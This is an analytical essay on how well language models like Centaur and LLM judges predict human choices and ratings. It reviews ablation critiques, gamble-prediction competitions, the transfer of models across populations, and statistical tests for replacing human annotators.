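A model's average fit covers only the conditions the experimenters happened to use. A more demanding test changes one condition and compares how the model and people respond. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur had never faced severe tests of this sort, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under them.

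The best-known example from Bowers and colleagues is digit span, in which people hear or see a list of digits and repeat it. Centaur does very well on the Psych-101 data, with a published score of 0.55 against 0.94 for the specialised model (both reprinted by Oh and Gobet). Lower is better, and guessing among ten digits would give 2.30. But when Bowers and colleagues made the lists longer, Centaur showed no human-like limit and sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, according to Bowers's (2025) posts about the work. People commonly manage about seven, according to O'Grady's news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025).

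The model can fit the data well and still have an absurd span because people get most digits right on lists of ordinary length, so a model can probably predict their answers mostly by copying the list. Only longer lists distinguish a model with a limited memory from one that copies.

Bowers and colleagues also asked Centaur to respond within one millisecond, which no person could do, and it still answered accurately. Bowers adds that Centaur predicts response times in that task very badly, although Binz and colleagues had reported a close match across many experiments. Both could be true, since a model can match response times well overall and still be far off in one task.

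Centaur's ability to repeat 256 digits matters more for simulating human reviewers than for psychology, where no one needs to simulate that. Limits on memory, attention and time are among the main reasons human reviewers miss errors. A simulated reviewer without those limits could catch a contradiction between lines 40 and 4,000 of a program that a tired engineer would miss, making the review process look safer than it is.

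### Removing information from the prompt

One test is to remove information that people need to do a task. If a model still predicts their choices well, its success must come from something else. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) applies this test to Centaur. In one task, people choose among 30 options, and neighbouring options pay similar amounts. Xie and Zhu deleted the purpose of the task and every payout, which left little more than the participant's past choices. In another, people judge a quantity from several cues, and they deleted the cues. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models. When they kept a task intact but deleted the past choices, Centaur fell behind those models. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

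Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts of four tasks in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two tasks when it was given only the past choices. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, though they report that the original prompts gave significantly better predictions than any of the altered ones.

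Both pairs of critics measured Centaur against the specialised models, so it matters how good those models are. The table gives negative log-likelihoods for Liu and Ding's four tasks, using Oh and Gobet's scores from running Centaur on their own altered prompts. Oh and Gobet's prompt with past choices also keeps a line naming the available keys.

| Task | Guessing | Specialised model | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, past choices only |
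|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 30 related options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judging from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Accepting trees for a garden | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Learning with several goals | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The specialised models do poorly here. In the garden task, the specialised model is worse than a coin toss. Centaur, given only past choices and no information about the trees, does exactly as well as a coin toss and so beats the specialised model. Liu and Ding had picked the four tasks where Centaur's published results were best, which probably favoured tasks with weak specialised models. Guessing is a better baseline, and against it, past choices alone still give Centaur about half of its full advantage in two of the tasks, a quarter in the cue task and none in the garden task.

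Oh and Gobet extended the test to 27 experiments and to eight of their own fine-tuned models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They measured what survives each alteration with a retention score:

R = (ln k − NLL of the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL of the full prompt)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing among them. R is 1 if the alteration leaves the model's score unchanged, 0 if the model then scores the same as guessing, and negative if it scores worse. For example, in the experiment on products rated by experts, Centaur scores 0.06 with the full prompt, and guessing scores 0.69. Without instructions Centaur scores 0.08, so R is 0.61/0.63, or 0.97. When generic words replace the experts' ratings, it scores 0.74 and R is −0.08, so Centaur clearly uses the ratings.

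Across the eight small models and 27 experiments, removing the instructions lowered average retention from 1.00 to 0.84. Oh and Gobet then also replaced what participants saw and were told with phrases such as "some points", but kept the layout of each trial, and retention fell to −0.12. With only the past choices left, it was −0.26. Masking the content accounted for about three quarters of the total drop. They conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout is enough to explain the models' accuracy.

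That conclusion is broadly right, but the average exaggerates it. Applying the same formula to the scores listed for Centaur gives a mean retention of about −0.2 with the content masked, while the median is close to 0.5. Five experiments with very large losses pull the mean down, and three of them are versions of the two-step task. In one version, each trial offers two of four spaceships. The masked prompt doesn't show which two, so a model has to spread its guesses over four keys, but the formula still treats guessing between two as chance. Guessing among four would give a loss of 1.39. Centaur's loss of 1.18 is better than that, yet the formula counts it as far below chance.

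In a typical experiment, Centaur keeps roughly half of its advantage over guessing when the content is removed, and about a quarter when it sees only past choices. Xie and Zhu are right that people's habits account for much of this advantage. They are wrong if they mean that the task makes no difference, because Centaur loses its advantage without the content when the answer depends on what is on the screen, as with the garden and the expert ratings. The altered prompts are also unlike anything in the training data, which may make the models look more dependent on content than they are. In two experiments, the small models did better with the trials removed entirely than with placeholders in them.

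### Whether the model uses its instructions

A retention of 0.84 without instructions is a concern for anyone who wants a simulated rater, because human raters work from guidelines. If a developer changes the guideline from "prefer the more thorough answer" to "prefer the shorter answer", a stand-in that barely used its instructions would keep giving the old ratings.

The number makes the evidence look more damning than it is, because in most of these experiments the instructions are redundant after a few trials. By then, the record shows which keys exist and what they do. One exception is a task in which people find their way through a subway network and the instructions say which key means north. Without those instructions, Centaur keeps only about a third of its advantage.

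Liu and Ding's false instruction has a different problem, because the prompt says always to choose J and then shows a participant who often chose something else. A model could sensibly predict that this participant will keep ignoring the instruction, whether or not it has understood the instruction itself. A fairer test would give people and the model the same changed guideline and compare how much their ratings change. Neither Liu and Ding nor Oh and Gobet collected new human data, so they couldn't make that comparison.

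### Shuffling the trials

A model can use past trials without using them sensibly. To check for this, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials into 50 random orders for each prediction and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied.

In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent and nobody received feedback, so the order of earlier sets should not matter, and shuffling them hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other experiment, 1,295 people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling the offers and answers produces a sequence that could never have occurred, and the models' predictions changed.

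A model that has learned the structure of each task should produce this result. The test is small, though, because Oh and Gobet found only one suitable experiment with independent trials. A model that ignored earlier sets of objects would also have passed the independent-trials half of the test.

### How people reach an answer

People doing a task leave traces of how they reached their answer. For example, they repeat a choice that was just rewarded, explore less as they learn, or forget the middle of a list before its ends. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared such traces in 97 people and three leading AI agents of 2025 on 30 short tasks. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Given a random person and a random agent on those tasks, a classifier that saw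 only the results picked out the person 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With the traces, it picked out the person 88% of the time.

Centaur accepts only text, so Rmus and colleagues tested it on three of the tasks, including the Wisconsin card test. The average distance between its traces and people's, measured by Cohen's d, was 0.44, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the agents. The classifier classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with at most 20% of any agent's. Training on human choices evidently made Centaur's behaviour more human-like in ways that go beyond the final answer.

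This result is more favorable to Centaur than that of Namazova and colleagues, who also used the card test, but the two are compatible because Centaur can be much closer to people than a commercial agent is and still make too many errors of the wrong kind. A distance of 0.44 is nearly what psychologists conventionally call medium. The classifier was also trained on the agents and not on Centaur, so one trained on Centaur too would probably detect more of its runs. Three of this study's four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably benefits if machines remain detectable.

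Rmus and colleagues then trained other models directly on the traces, penalising any gap between the model's average behaviour and people's. Distance fell to 0.22, and the classifier labelled 66% of runs as human. That figure was 39% on traces left out of training and 20% on tasks left out of training, the latter lower than Centaur's. A developer who trains a stand-in to pass a validation test therefore learns little when it passes, and has to keep some tests out of training.

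### Whether prediction is enough without a theory

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Bowers and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and that even if Centaur passed every test, psychologists would learn nothing from it about how people think. O'Grady reports Bowers's comparison with an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time even though their mechanisms have little in common.

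Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of applying a theory that explains a person's behaviour to a machine because the machine's output looks the same. To show that a good fit proves little, they gave other language models a description of how the two-step task works, without training them on the task. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without such training also matched brain scans well, so a model can achieve either result without learning from human choices.

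Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) take a milder position in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, which distinguishes explanatory models from behavioural proxies. They point out that a model can fit well on average and still fail on the one contrast that the experiment was built to test. They want researchers to state in advance which contrast matters, then compare versions of a model to find which of its features produces the match. But they credit Centaur for its breadth, because an accidental match is less likely across many experiments than in one.

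Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a developer. Namazova and colleagues, who criticize Centaur, note that chemists use AlphaFold even though it predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold. A simulated participant could be just as useful without explaining anything. Oh and Gobet agree that their models are not theories, since they specify no mechanism.

A theory can predict behavior in situations nobody has tested. For example, a theory in which people hold about seven items in memory predicts that reviewers will do worse on longer files. Centaur has no such theory to show where its predictions will stop working, so each new use needs its own test against people. Researchers may not always have to choose between prediction and explanation, however. Oh and Gobet describe a system called GeCCo, in which a language model writes candidate theories as short computer programs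 and revises them to fit the data. In four areas of psychology, these programs predicted people's behavior at least as well as Centaur did, and a person can read them.

### Finding the gaps in a theory

Scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020, is the least demanding use of a model like Centaur. To find where a simple theory goes wrong, a psychologist compares it with a flexible model trained on the same behaviour, and looks for choices that the flexible model predicted and the theory didn't. This works better than looking for the theory's largest errors, because many large errors come from noise in people's choices that no theory could predict.

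Suppose the theory gives option A a 60% chance in two problems. In the first, the flexible model also gives A 60%, and the person picks B. Both models have an error of 0.92, so there is probably nothing to learn from this problem. In the second, the flexible model gives A 95%, and the person picks A. The theory's error is 0.51 and the flexible model's is 0.05. The gap of 0.46 marks a problem where behaviour was more predictable than the theory implied.

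Binz and colleagues used this method to improve the rule for choosing between rated products. Oh and Gobet describe two other cases. A network trained on 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game exposed failures in a theory of human planning that the raw data had not revealed. Another network, trained on about 13,000 gambling problems, picked up regularities that none of the 21 existing theories accounted for.

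The same approach would work on raters. A developer could start from the rule that people prefer the longer answer, then read the pairs where a flexible model most confidently predicts the opposite. Perhaps raters prefer shorter answers to simple questions. The developer would then check the new rule on real ratings, so a mistaken suggestion would waste some reading time but never enter the training data as a human judgment. This doesn't entirely remove the shortcut problem. If the flexible model predicts better than the rule because raters tend to click the same side twice in a row, the largest disagreements will reflect that habit and won't show the developer how raters judge answers.

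## Why do predictions of human choice fail outside the experiments they were trained on?

Psychologists and economists have studied choices between gambles more closely than almost any other human decision, so gambles are a good way to test how a model performs outside its training data. A typical problem, taken from Centaur's training data, offers a choice between an 80% chance of 4 points and a guaranteed 3 points.

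A model of this task predicts what share of people will choose each option. If it predicts 70% and the true share is 60%, the squared error is 0.01. Researchers average the squared errors over all problems and take the square root to get the model's typical error. An average of 0.01 gives a typical error of 10 percentage points.

### A psychological theory against learning algorithms

*Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) describes a public competition in 2015 to predict people's choices, in which entrants had to capture 14 classic biases with a single model. The data came from 446 students at two Israeli universities and covered 150 problems. Each student faced a problem 25 times and, from the sixth time on, saw what both options had paid.

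The organisers supplied a baseline called BEAST (for "best estimate and sampling tools"), which proved hard to beat. BEAST simulates 4,000 people, each of whom takes gamble A over gamble B when

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, ST is the average of a few outcomes the person imagines, and e is random noise. Suppose A is the gamble on 4 points and B is the certain 3. The best estimate favours A by 0.2, because A is worth 3.2 points on average. A pessimist, who imagines the worst outcome of each, compares 0 with 3 and leans towards B. Someone who cares only about winning something also leans towards B, as does someone who treats all outcomes as equally likely, since A then looks worth only 2. A person who wants to avoid regret leans towards A, because it turns out better 80% of the time. The simulated people differ in how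 strongly they follow each of these habits, and BEAST's prediction is the share of them who take A.

BEAST's typical error on the test problems was 10 points. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports errors of 23 to 27 points for standard learning algorithms given only the numbers describing each gamble. The winning entry was a slightly extended version of BEAST that used no machine learning.

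A second competition, in 2018, drew 20 entries. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that the only entry without behavioural theory came 16th. The winner combined BEAST with machine learning. One would have to observe about 24 people before their average choice predicted the next person's better than the winner did. The figure was about 23 for the runner-up, which was based on BEAST and used no machine learning, and about 15 for the entry without theory.

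BEAST also beat prospect theory on 48 problems without feedback. Its typical error was 10 points, compared with 14 for the best version of prospect theory that Plonsky and colleagues tried. These problems were expected to favor prospect theory, since BEAST's main assumptions are about the effects of feedback. But the ranking depends on the collection of problems. *Beyond analytic bounds*, a paper on how to compare such models, describes a contest between 58 published models that a variant of prospect theory won. That contest used a different large collection of gambles, each with at most two outcomes.

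### Adding data to the theory

Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new problems of the kind used in 2015, ran BEAST on each, and trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions. They then fine-tuned the network on the real human choices in very small steps, so that it would correct BEAST's errors without losing what it had learned from BEAST. They call the result a cognitive model prior. On the 2015 test problems, it reduced the typical error to 7.3 points, compared with 8.4 for the best earlier method.

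The team also collected a far larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems from online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Starting from BEAST cut the network's typical error from about 20 points to 13 when it trained on only 1% of the training problems, but gave almost no advantage when it trained on all of them.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared families of theories on almost 10,000 of these problems. They constrained a neural network to each family and trained it to find the best theory within that family. A network that could adjust only how people value payoffs identified the more popular option in 81.4% of problems. Letting it adjust the probabilities as well raised this to 82.3%. A network with no constraints, in which the value of one gamble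 could depend on the other, reached 84.8%. BEAST fell behind this network as the training data grew.

The same approach has since worked on games between two players. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 90,000 decisions, and it predicted choices better than the leading theories did (*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*). Peterson and colleagues also repeated their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants. These results might suggest that enough data makes theory unnecessary, but the new participants were also online workers, so repeating the findings did not test whether they hold outside that group.

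### Students and online workers

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether what these networks learn carries over from one group to another. Conditions favoured transfer, because Bourgin and colleagues had sampled their problems from the same space as the 2015 competition and modelled their screen on the competition's. Thomas and colleagues trained models on either the students' or the online workers' choices and tested them on both. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, with the typical error in percentage points in brackets.

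| Model | Tested on students | Tested on online workers |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to students | 0.98 (9.9) | 2.53 (15.9) |
| Network trained on BEAST, then students | 0.53 (7.3) | 2.77 (16.6) |
| The same network with added noise | 1.43 (12.0) | 1.53 (12.4) |
| Random forest with psychological features, trained on students | 1.10 (10.5) | 1.76 (13.3) |
| Network trained on BEAST, then online workers | 1.38 (11.7) | 1.00 (10.0) |
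| Network trained on online workers only | 1.94 (13.9) | 1.30 (11.4) |

It is safest to compare models within a column, because each problem in choices13k has answers from only about 16 people, which makes the choice shares uncertain and increases any model's error. Even so, the network trained on students missed the workers' choices by 16.6 points, while one trained on other workers' choices missed them by 10. Both networks trained on the online data predicted the students' choices worse than BEAST did, despite training on thousands of extra problems.

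The problems themselves did not cause the failure. The network trained on students was off by only 8 points when predicting how other students at the same two universities answered new problems from the 2018 competition.

Thomas and colleagues found that the networks disagreed most on problems where one gamble was clearly better than the other. The extreme case is stochastic dominance, in which one gamble has at least as good a chance of paying at least any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. For example, a gamble that pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% dominates one that pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. In nearly all such problems, students chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time, while online workers chose it 62% to 97% of the time.

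Choices closer to an even split are what one would expect from people who guess more often. The team therefore added noise to the network trained on students, using the formula

p′ = g · 0.5 + (1 − g) / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^f)

Here p is the share of students the network predicts will choose an option, and p′ is the corresponding share of online workers. In the model, a proportion g of the workers guess at random, and the factor f, when it is below 1, pulls the other workers' choices towards 50%. In the best fit, g was 0.276 and f was 0.624. If 95% of students would choose a gamble, the formula predicts that 76% of online workers will. If 60% of students would, it predicts 55%.

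These two numbers closed more than half of the gap between the networks on the online data. They made predictions for the students worse, as expected if the extra noise comes from the online workers.

The team estimated both numbers from the online workers' choices, so a developer who wanted to adjust a model this way would first have to collect judgments from the new group. But estimating two numbers takes far less data than training a network.

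The good fit doesn't prove that a quarter of the online workers were guessing, either. The students made 750 choices each in a laboratory and earned 45 shekels on average. The online workers made about 200 choices for 75 cents plus a bonus of one tenth of a randomly chosen reward. The bonus was zero if that reward was negative, so a loss of 50 cost a worker no more than a loss of 1. Inattention, lower stakes and less practice could all push choices towards an even split, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Thomas and colleagues also doubt that laboratory data are the gold standard, since online workers in one earlier study passed an attention check more often than laboratory participants.

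The unconstrained network had therefore learned some facts about human choice and some about how a particular group behaved in a particular setting. Its test score could not distinguish between the two, because the test problems came from the same group.

### How much a theory helps

Models that used more theory lost less accuracy when they moved between groups. When Thomas and colleagues tested the network trained on online workers on students, pretraining on BEAST reduced its error from 13.9 to 11.7 points. The random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, shows a similar effect in the other direction, from students to online workers. It received features drawn from psychological research, such as how likely one gamble is to pay more than the other. It predicted students less accurately than the network did, but online workers more accurately. A developer who picked the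 model with the best score on students would therefore have picked the one that transferred worse.

The winner of the 2018 competition, now called BEAST-GB, takes this combination further. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The trees receive the numbers that describe the gambles, 13 features based on the habits in BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either the 13 features or BEAST's prediction, accuracy fell. The finished model's predictions stay close to BEAST's, with a correlation of 0.963.

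*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that BEAST-GB predicts choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also reports that BEAST-GB generalises robustly to unseen experimental contexts, and predicts choices there better than direct generalisation from people's choices in other contexts. This is the most encouraging result on transfer for gambles. It doesn't contradict Thomas and colleagues, because their network had learned from BEAST's predictions but did not receive BEAST's prediction for each new problem as an input.

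Building BEAST took years of research on one narrow task. Developers have no comparably tested theory of how people rate chatbot answers, so they can't yet build an equivalent of BEAST-GB for raters.

The scores for gambles also make the models look better at predicting individuals than they are. In *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Srivastava and Sifar (2022) find it surprising that BEAST explains more than 90% of the variance in choices, given how random such choices are. This is partly because the models predict the share of a group that picks an option, and averaging over the group cancels out most of the randomness. When Peterson and colleagues fitted their best interpretable model to individuals, its typical error was about 24 points. Standing in for a panel of raters is therefore a more realistic aim than standing in for a single rater.

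### Language models on new experiments

A language model receives the instructions and has been trained on a great deal of text about people, so it might predict choices in a new experiment better than a network that only receives payoffs and probabilities. Binz and colleagues' tests of Centaur on new experiments, described earlier, gave this idea some support. Oh and Gobet tested the idea across model sizes, using the small models they had fine-tuned on Psych-101.

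Their main comparison covers eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For new participants in familiar experiments, the models' negative log-likelihoods ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, a spread of 0.028 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread of 0.244. These scores correspond to typical probabilities for people's actual responses of 58% to 60% in the familiar experiments and 36% to 45% in the new ones.

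Model size made little difference on the experiments the models were trained on. Fine-tuning improved the eight models' scores by 0.188 on average, while going from the smallest Qwen model to the largest added only 0.019. A larger adapter could make up for that gap, as the 0.6-billion-weight model with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.513, slightly better than the 14-billion-weight model with a rank-4 adapter. On new experiments, however, the largest model in each family was clearly the best. A developer who compared these models by testing them on more participants from the same experiments would see no reason to choose the larger one, and would discover the difference only after deployment.

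Some of the wider spread may reflect harder experiments, since models that predict poorly on average have more room to differ. But fine-tuning also helped small models catch up with larger ones much more on familiar experiments than on new ones. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model ten times larger was better by 0.062 nats on familiar experiments and 0.118 on new ones. After fine-tuning, its advantage was 0.014 nats on familiar experiments and 0.104 on new ones.

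All fourteen models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned beat the best untuned model on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. A small model with specialised training can therefore do worse than a larger model without it when the task changes. This doesn't show that training on human choices made the other eleven worse, because the untuned model had 14 billion weights and the smallest fine-tuned model had 0.135 billion.

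Training on more participants would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data, the improvement got smaller, falling from 0.016 to 0.008 nats over four doublings for the largest model. Every subset they used included all 160 experiments, so they could not measure the effect of adding a wider range of experiments, which they suspect would help more.

### A changed word

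In Oh and Gobet's test, many things about the experiments changed at once. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that kept the task fixed and changed a few words. The team took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research, in which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95, and rewrote each so that it looked almost the same but meant something else. In one scenario, a man cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him", which the new version changes to "to shave him". The team asked 374 Americans to rate either the old or the new scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets.

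On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama and 0.61 for Centaur. People's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average between the two versions, but GPT-4o-mini's changed by only 0.4 and Centaur's by 1.25.

The failure is clear in individual scenarios. People rated the shaming at −2.9 and the shaving at +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.9 and −3.8. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at +2.6, and the model rated it at +3.9. When the prisoners were rightfully convicted, people's average rating fell to −1.4, while the model's fell only to +3.8.

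Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings, but their data support a weaker claim. Llama and Centaur responded to many of the changes, and their ratings of the old and new scenarios were not significantly more correlated than people's after correction for multiple tests. People also gave the new scenarios milder ratings, mostly near the middle of the scale, and correlations tend to fall when ratings are bunched together. However, this bunching can't explain the results for the prisoner and beard scenarios.

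The models are also old, and a current one would probably notice that "shaving" isn't "shaming". But it would also have to predict how people will rate the changed scenario, not just decide whether the act is wrong. For example, it would have to predict that people will rate the release of rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.4 on average, with wide disagreement. Centaur's training on human choices was meant to teach this kind of prediction, but it gave Centaur no advantage over Llama here.

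Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical argument by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If that is right, every stand-in fails on some inputs, but the argument doesn't show which ones or whether a rater would ever encounter them.

### From laboratory choices to ratings

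A dozen numbers describe a gamble in the competitions, so 13,000 problems can cover the possibilities fairly densely, but no dataset can cover the possible chatbot answers that densely. Even changing how a gamble is described creates a new prediction problem. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), for example, fine-tuned its models on a separate dataset of choices between gambles described in words instead of numbers.

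Answers to be rated are almost by definition new stimuli, and a single word can determine whether an answer is correct. In the seasons example, replacing "closest" with "farthest" would make the sentence about July true, but most raters wouldn't react to the change. The participants who read about the beard did react to one changed letter. A model that ignores small changes would predict people's responses well in the seasons example and badly in the beard example, while a model that responds to every change would do the reverse. A developer can test for this by making small edits to answers, some obvious and some that only an expert would notice, and collecting human ratings of the original and edited versions.

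Rating also differs in structure from the gambling experiments, where participants face the same problem repeatedly and learn what each option paid. Raters usually see a pair of answers once and may never find out whether their judgment was sound. They may also have to give a score, choose a tie or explain themselves. Oh and Gobet measured the risk that such differences create, which is a reason to start from a large base model and to hold out whole types of rating task for testing. Holding out only some of the raters would repeat the easy test on which all eight models looked alike.

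A change of population matters even when the items stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a stand-in on careful in-house raters, 95% of whom prefer one answer to another, and uses it to predict a crowd that differs from them in the same way that the online workers differed from the students. In that crowd, 76% would prefer the same answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' rewards would shrink from 2.9 to 1.2, although the crowd might share the in-house raters' values and just pay less attention.

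The damage depends on what the developer needs the stand-in for. Noise of this kind moves every share towards 50% but never past it, so the majority's choice stays the same. A stand-in trained on the wrong group could therefore still be adequate for picking the more popular answer, but it could be badly wrong about how often reviewers will approve a dangerous command, because that depends on how many of them are careless. Practice can also change a population, as it changed the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

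Centaur was trained on both choices13k and the data from the 2018 competition, so it could in principle adjust to such differences when its prompt contains earlier ratings from the new group.

Differences in incentives are the hardest to judge from these studies. In the gambling experiments, a participant's choices affected the payment. A rater generally earns the same whichever answer she prefers, while a reviewer who approves a harmful command may lose her files or her job. A model fitted to the paid testers of Claude Code's permission requests could therefore predict poorly how overseers with something to lose would choose. The comparison between students and online workers can't show how much pay matters, because the people, the setting and the pay all differed. To isolate the effect of pay, a developer could give the same items to two halves of one rater pool, pay one half a flat fee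 and the other for accuracy, and test whether a model trained on the flat-fee half predicts the other half's answers.

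## When may a model's ratings replace a person's?

A developer who wants a stand-in for a new task can have people rate a sample of the items and compare the model's ratings with theirs. The usual comparison treats the majority's answer on each item as correct and counts how often the model matches it. That count isn't enough to decide whether the model may replace a rater, because individual people also disagree with the majority.

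### People also miss the majority

If every pair of answers in a task splits the raters 73 to 27, as the seasons pair does, a typical rater matches the majority on 73% of pairs. A model that matches the majority on 75% therefore does slightly better than the people it would replace. But people label photographs of everyday objects correctly about 94% of the time, so a model that scored 75% on those photographs would not be good enough to replace them.

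*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model can replace human raters. GPT-4o qualified on a task that involved choosing the relation between two words from a list of 16. It matched the human raters' majority answer on only 38% of items, but two human raters agreed with each other on only 33%. On another task, comparing two conversations with a chatbot, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items and didn't qualify.

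A human rater's own vote also counts towards the majority, which raises her score. When three people choose between two answers, she misses the majority only if both of the others disagree with her. The model's score gets no such boost, because its rating isn't counted in the majority.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test removes that advantage by leaving out one rater at a time. For each item, it measures how well the model's label and the left-out rater's label each match the labels of the remaining raters.

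Suppose the model does at least as well as the left-out rater on 80% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 85% (ties count for both). Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance from the rater's figure. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. If the rater is a crowdworker, the rater's figure drops to 75%, and the model beats this rater if a t-test shows that its 5-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests. The procedure needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

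On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with some prompt. Those models date from the time of GPT-4o, so the pass rates are mostly of historical interest. A more lasting problem is that the test requires the same people to rate every item, while large rating projects usually have many people each rate a few. Of the 20 datasets Omar and colleagues collected, 11 didn't meet the requirements.

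### Swapping one label in a panel

Omar and colleagues, a team that includes Calderon, Reichart and Dror, designed AltRA-Test for such projects. It needs several human labels for each item but never uses the raters' identities. The idea is to swap one human label for the model's and check whether the panel still agrees about as well as before. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic:

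R = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If raters disagree in 20% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, R is 0.60. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

1. From the N rated items, draw N at random with replacement, so that some items come up twice and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick k of its human labels at random. These make up the human panel.
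3. Replace one of the k labels, again at random, with the model's label. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Compute the agreement of the human panels, R_h, and of the mixed panels, R_m.
5. Compute the adjusted gap, (R_m − R_h) + ε, where the margin ε is c · (k_c/k) · (1 − R_h).
6. Repeat all this several hundred times and find the value that only 5% of the adjusted gaps fall below. The model passes if this value is above zero.

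The constant c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement the developer will accept. Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. They calibrated this value on panels of three, so k_c is 3. The ratio k_c/k shrinks the margin for larger panels, where a single swapped label matters less.

Suppose panels of three people agree at 0.60. The margin is 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04. If the mixed panels agree at 0.57, the gap is −0.03 and the adjusted gap is +0.01. The model passes only if the 5% quantile of the adjusted gap is also above zero. If the adjusted gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across draws, that quantile is about −0.02 and the model fails. The standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.006, which would take roughly eleven times as many items.

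The margin lets the model's disagreement with people exceed their disagreement with each other by more than 10%, because the model takes part in only two of the three comparisons in a panel of three. If it uses each label about as often as people do, a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement means that the model disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other. In the example, it could disagree with them 23% of the time instead of 20%.

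Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated raters, so they knew the correct labels and could set how often the humans and the model made mistakes. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the more accurate models. Tasks with two possible labels are harder, and on those the test passed 82% of the more accurate models even with 200 items. A developer whose raters choose between two answers should therefore collect more than the 100 items that often suffice for other tasks.

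One real dataset, the photographs of everyday objects, comes with correct labels. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did.

### Where judge models pass and fail

The main experiment covered 18 judge models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Because not every model accepts every kind of input, this gave 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which has the judge reason before it answers, 71 pairs (35%) passed. When each judge used the prompting method that suited it best, 95 (47%) passed. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five methods on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

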